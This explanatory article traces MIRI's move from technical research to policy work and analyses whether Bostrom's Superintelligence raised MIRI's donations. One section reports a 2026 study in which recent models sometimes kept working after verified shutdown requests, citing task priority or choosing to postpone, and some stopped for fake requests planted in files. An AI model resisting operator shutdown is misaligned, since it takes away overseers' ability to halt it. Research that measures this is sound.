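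From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into new research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI then looked for other plans and in 2023 made policy and communications its priorities. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said in 2024 that MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

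Soares and Fallenstein had imagined that a mature theory would become urgent "in a few decades", but in an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that general AI would arrive in nine years. If they were right, and if deep learning produced general AI before other approaches did, this was the situation in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected the agenda to be least useful. By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was supporting only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

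### Shutdown requests and current models

Researchers can now test a simple form of corrigibility on working systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of half-finished computing tasks and tested whether seven recent models complied. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. No model complied every time, and the highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

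Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, the model explained that the task took priority. This resembles the incentive in MIRI's shutdown problem, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Nearly a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions were more innocent, because the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

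Without the signature check, non-compliance on command-line tasks rose from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But obeying every request is also dangerous, since anyone could halt a system by planting a message in a file. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more compliant models, stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests like this. These results suggest that current models usually accept shutdown when they can tell who is asking. The results are weaker evidence about the systems that worried MIRI, because nothing serious was at stake in the tests, and they did not examine whether a model would deceive its operators or build successors that ignore them.

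## Whether Superintelligence brought in more money

Bostrom's book made little visible difference to MIRI's income in 2014. Contributions rose by 28% in 2015, but an anonymous gift and a set of grants funded by Elon Musk together exceeded the increase. Musk had read the book and recommended it, so some of that money may be due to the book. Ordinary giving grew too, though by then a conference on AI risk had also drawn attention to MIRI's cause.

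### Public attention in 2014

*Superintelligence* first appeared in Britain, on 3 July 2014 according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*, and reached American shops at the start of September. On 3 August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as quoted in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reports that by October Musk had said HAL 9000, the hostile computer in the *Space Odyssey* series, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

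The physicist Stephen Hawking began warning about AI before the book came out. In May 2014 he and three other scientists wrote in a British newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that creating AI might be the last big event in human history, and they named MIRI as one of the few institutes doing serious research on the risks. Hawking repeated the warning to the BBC on 2 December, the day after MIRI opened its winter drive. He was answering a question about new communication software, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, which doesn't mention Bostrom. Some of the year's publicity would probably have come without the book.

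MIRI also helped create the publicity. In its summer appeal, MIRI (2014) included promotion of the book in the United States among the activities donors could support. Bostrom's American tour included stops at Harvard, Microsoft and Google, and the Future of Humanity Institute's programme (2014) ends with MIRI's event in Berkeley on 12 September. Three days later, the researcher Katja Grace began MIRI's weekly online discussions of the book, announced in *Superintelligence reading group*.

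In MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), Muehlhauser listed the talk and the reading group as accomplishments. He did not argue that public interest in AI risk was a reason to give, although he could easily have pointed to the Financial Times, which had recently run a story on MIRI and others and had put Bostrom's book at the top of its summer science reading list. The appeal mentions only the analysis MIRI wrote in response to the story.

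### MIRI's income in 2014

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. The amounts below are approximate, and those for the two drives include the matching money.

| Source | Amount | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer matching challenge | $400,000 | 32% |
| Winter matching challenge | $200,000 | 16% |
| SV Gives | $175,000 | 14% |
| Thiel's outright gift | $150,000 | 12% |
| Jed McCaleb | $105,000 | 8% |
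| Everything else | $208,000 | 17% |

The total was far below MIRI's stretch goal of $1.7 million, although that goal covered the twelve months from March 2014, so the periods don't quite match. It was also slightly below the 2013 total. Muehlhauser attributed the drop to a single gift of about $525,000 in 2013 from McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and wrote that fundraising grew slightly excluding McCaleb's gifts in both years.

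According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), donors other than McCaleb gave about $1.04 million from March 2013 to February 2014, not counting gifts in kind. The equivalent for calendar 2014 is $1.13 million, or roughly 9% more. But $175,000 of this came from SV Gives, and the earlier list has nothing comparable. Without that event, giving would have fallen by about 8% if none of its donors had given at another time, though many probably would have.

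SV Gives also accounts for most of the growth in new donors, who mainly made small gifts. It took place on 6 May, two months before *Superintelligence* was published in Britain, so the book did not cause most of that growth.

MIRI's fundraising was already improving before *Superintelligence* was published. Funding grew by about 75% in 2013, and in January 2014 MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) called 2013 "by far" the institute's most successful fundraising year. McCaleb gave a third of that year's money.

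The book might have taken longer to affect donations. MIRI had found it very hard to win donors who hadn't already spent a long time around effective altruism, applied rationality or ideas about AI risk. It usually steered new contacts towards those communities before asking them for money, so someone who discovered MIRI through Bostrom in the autumn of 2014 might not have donated for a year or more. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 the year before how they had first come across it. Of about 35 people who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he was publishing online.

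### Comparing the drives

MIRI's fundraisers offer another way to look for an effect.

| Drive | Match | Total, with match | Donors | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2012 | 1:1, up to $115,000 | $230,000 | not published | 45 |
| Winter 2013 | 1:1 or 3:1, up to $250,000 | $333,000 to $400,000 | not published | 13 or more |
| Summer 2014 | 1:1, up to $200,000 | over $400,000 | 116 | 25 |
| Winter 2014 | 1:1, up to $100,000 | over $200,000 | 83 | 17 |
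| Summer 2015 | none | $631,957 | 263 | about 42 |

The range for winter 2013 is inferred because MIRI did not publish a total. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* says that the drive produced ten "new large donors", whose gifts of at least $5,000 each qualified for the three-for-one match. Those gifts drew at least $150,000 from Thiel, which left at most $100,000 of his matching money for donors at the ordinary rate. Donors other than Thiel therefore gave between $83,000 and $150,000.

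Donors other than the matchers gave about $8,000 a day in the summer of 2014 and about $5,900 a day in the winter. The number of donors per day hardly changed, at 4.6 in the summer and 4.9 in the winter, so the drop came from smaller gifts. If Musk, Hawking and the American edition had brought MIRI many new donors, the winter drive should have had more donors per day than this.

However, the comparison is weak evidence. The summer drive began 18 days after the book's British publication, and Musk tweeted in the middle of it, so it is not a clean baseline for giving before the book. Even so, the drive reached its cap only on its last day, according to MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014). Seasonal differences also complicate the comparison. December is the last chance for American donors to claim a deduction for the tax year, which would tend to raise winter giving, but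 many regular supporters had already given in May or over the summer, which would tend to lower it.

MIRI closed the winter drive once donors had reached its $100,000 cap, so the total excludes any later gifts. At the same pace, donors would have given about $235,000 by the January deadline. But any uncounted surge in December must have been limited, because all gifts outside the named sources came to about $208,000 for the whole year.

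Only the 2012 and 2013 winter drives took place entirely before the book was published. In 2012 donors gave about $2,600 a day, and MIRI had to extend the drive by 15 days. The 2013 drive, which had a more generous match, finished early. MIRI's pages don't give its start date, so we can't tell whether the 2014 drive raised money faster than the 2013 drive.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the money of 2015

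In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI, Bostrom's institute and Musk also took part. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares recalls that he arrived ready to defend the idea that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but people there quickly agreed there was work to do. He called the conference the turning point. The conference led to a widely signed open letter and a list of research priorities that cited MIRI's work extensively. Musk then gave FLI $10 million to distribute as research grants.

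MIRI won $299,310 of this money in the summer. Of that, $250,000 was for three years of work on the technical agenda, and the rest was for AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about how AI might develop. The award was about 50% more than the winter drive had raised, but only 3% of Musk's gift. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new research centre. If the book did bring money into the field, most of it went to other groups.

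Two weeks later MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, this time citing public attention as one reason to give. In its appeal, MIRI (2015) starts with Bostrom's book, followed by the open letter and the FLI grants, and then asks donors to help it use the opportunity. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than twice as many donors as the previous summer.

The rise in money was smaller than it looks. In 2014 three large donors had put up $200,000 as a match, whereas in 2015 there was no match and large gifts counted towards the total. It is fairer to include the match in the 2014 figure, which makes the increase 58%, from $400,000 to $632,000, in a drive that ran for about 17 days longer. Counted this way, MIRI took in about $16,000 a day in the summer of 2014 and $15,000 a day in the summer of 2015. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $219,000 at some point in 2015. If that gift came during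 the summer drive, everyone else gave about $413,000, hardly more than in 2014. The number of donors per day, which rose from 4.6 to about 6.3, is better evidence of wider interest.

Comparing winter drives removes the difference in season. The 2015 winter drive raised $328,148 without a match, while the 2014 drive raised a little over $200,000, including Thiel's money. But the 2014 drive had a cap, so this comparison probably overstates the growth.

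MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) puts contributions for the whole year at $1,584,109, about $347,000 more than in 2014. The anonymous gift and the $166,943 that MIRI received in FLI grants that year come to $386,000. At least another $137,000 came from Raising for Effective Giving, which collects money for charities that effective altruists favour, and its partner, the Effective Altruism Foundation. Thiel, who had given $250,000 in 2014, stopped supporting MIRI, which also lost McCaleb's $105,000.

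Leaving all of these out gives a rough measure of ordinary giving:

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All contributions | $1,238,000 | $1,584,000 |
| Thiel and McCaleb | −$355,000 | |
| Anonymous gift and FLI grants | | −$386,000 |
| Raising for Effective Giving and partner | | −$137,000 |
| Remaining gifts | $883,000 | $1,061,000 |

The remaining gifts grew by about 20%. This is the best sign in the accounts that attention to AI risk was reaching MIRI's wider base of donors, although MIRI's new fundraising method and recent hiring could also explain it. The number of first-time donors fell from 2014 to 2015, because SV Gives had brought in so many in 2014. Growth did not continue at the same rate in 2016, when MIRI's main drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors, according to Soares, and missed its $750,000 target, though later gifts made up the difference.

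### The book or the conference

MIRI's leaders gave slightly different accounts of when they decided to grow. Soares wrote in July 2015 that MIRI had concluded in January, shortly after the conference, that funding for the field was about to improve, and had begun preparing to grow. A year later Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that MIRI had planned to expand its research team after seeing signs of rising interest in 2014, and that the response to the book and the conference then suggested it could expand faster.

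The accounts are compatible if MIRI already meant to grow and decided in January to speed up. MIRI's strategic plan of June 2014 supports this. Muehlhauser wrote in it, three weeks before the book came out, that it was "time to scale". The book may have encouraged MIRI to expand, but it was not the original reason.

Musk is the clearest link between the book and MIRI's income. He recommended *Superintelligence* about five months before he gave FLI the $10 million. But Soares thought Musk gave because he was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem, which suggests that the conference prompted the gift. Musk also had other sources for his worries. In August 2014 he recommended *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book by James Barrat that discusses MIRI at length.

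The conference was connected to the book. The Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom* (2014) records that FLI hosted Bostrom's talk at Harvard in September. FLI's organisers were therefore helping to publicise the book four months before the Puerto Rico meeting, and some of the researchers may have accepted the invitation because of it. But FLI might well have held a similar meeting anyway, since it already existed when the book came out and Max Tegmark, who organised the conference, had signed the newspaper article with Hawking in May.

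Donors left little evidence of why they gave. About a dozen people announced gifts in the comments on the LessWrong version of MIRI's 2015 summer appeal (MIRI, 2015). One called the past year's developments "very promising", and none mentioned the book. Most of these commenters probably knew MIRI's work already, so a popular book was less likely to influence them than other donors.

If Musk's gift was entirely due to the book, the book brought MIRI $166,943 in 2015, about 11% of that year's contributions, with smaller payments due in the next two years. If Musk would have given anyway, the book brought in only some unknown part of the 20% growth in ordinary giving.
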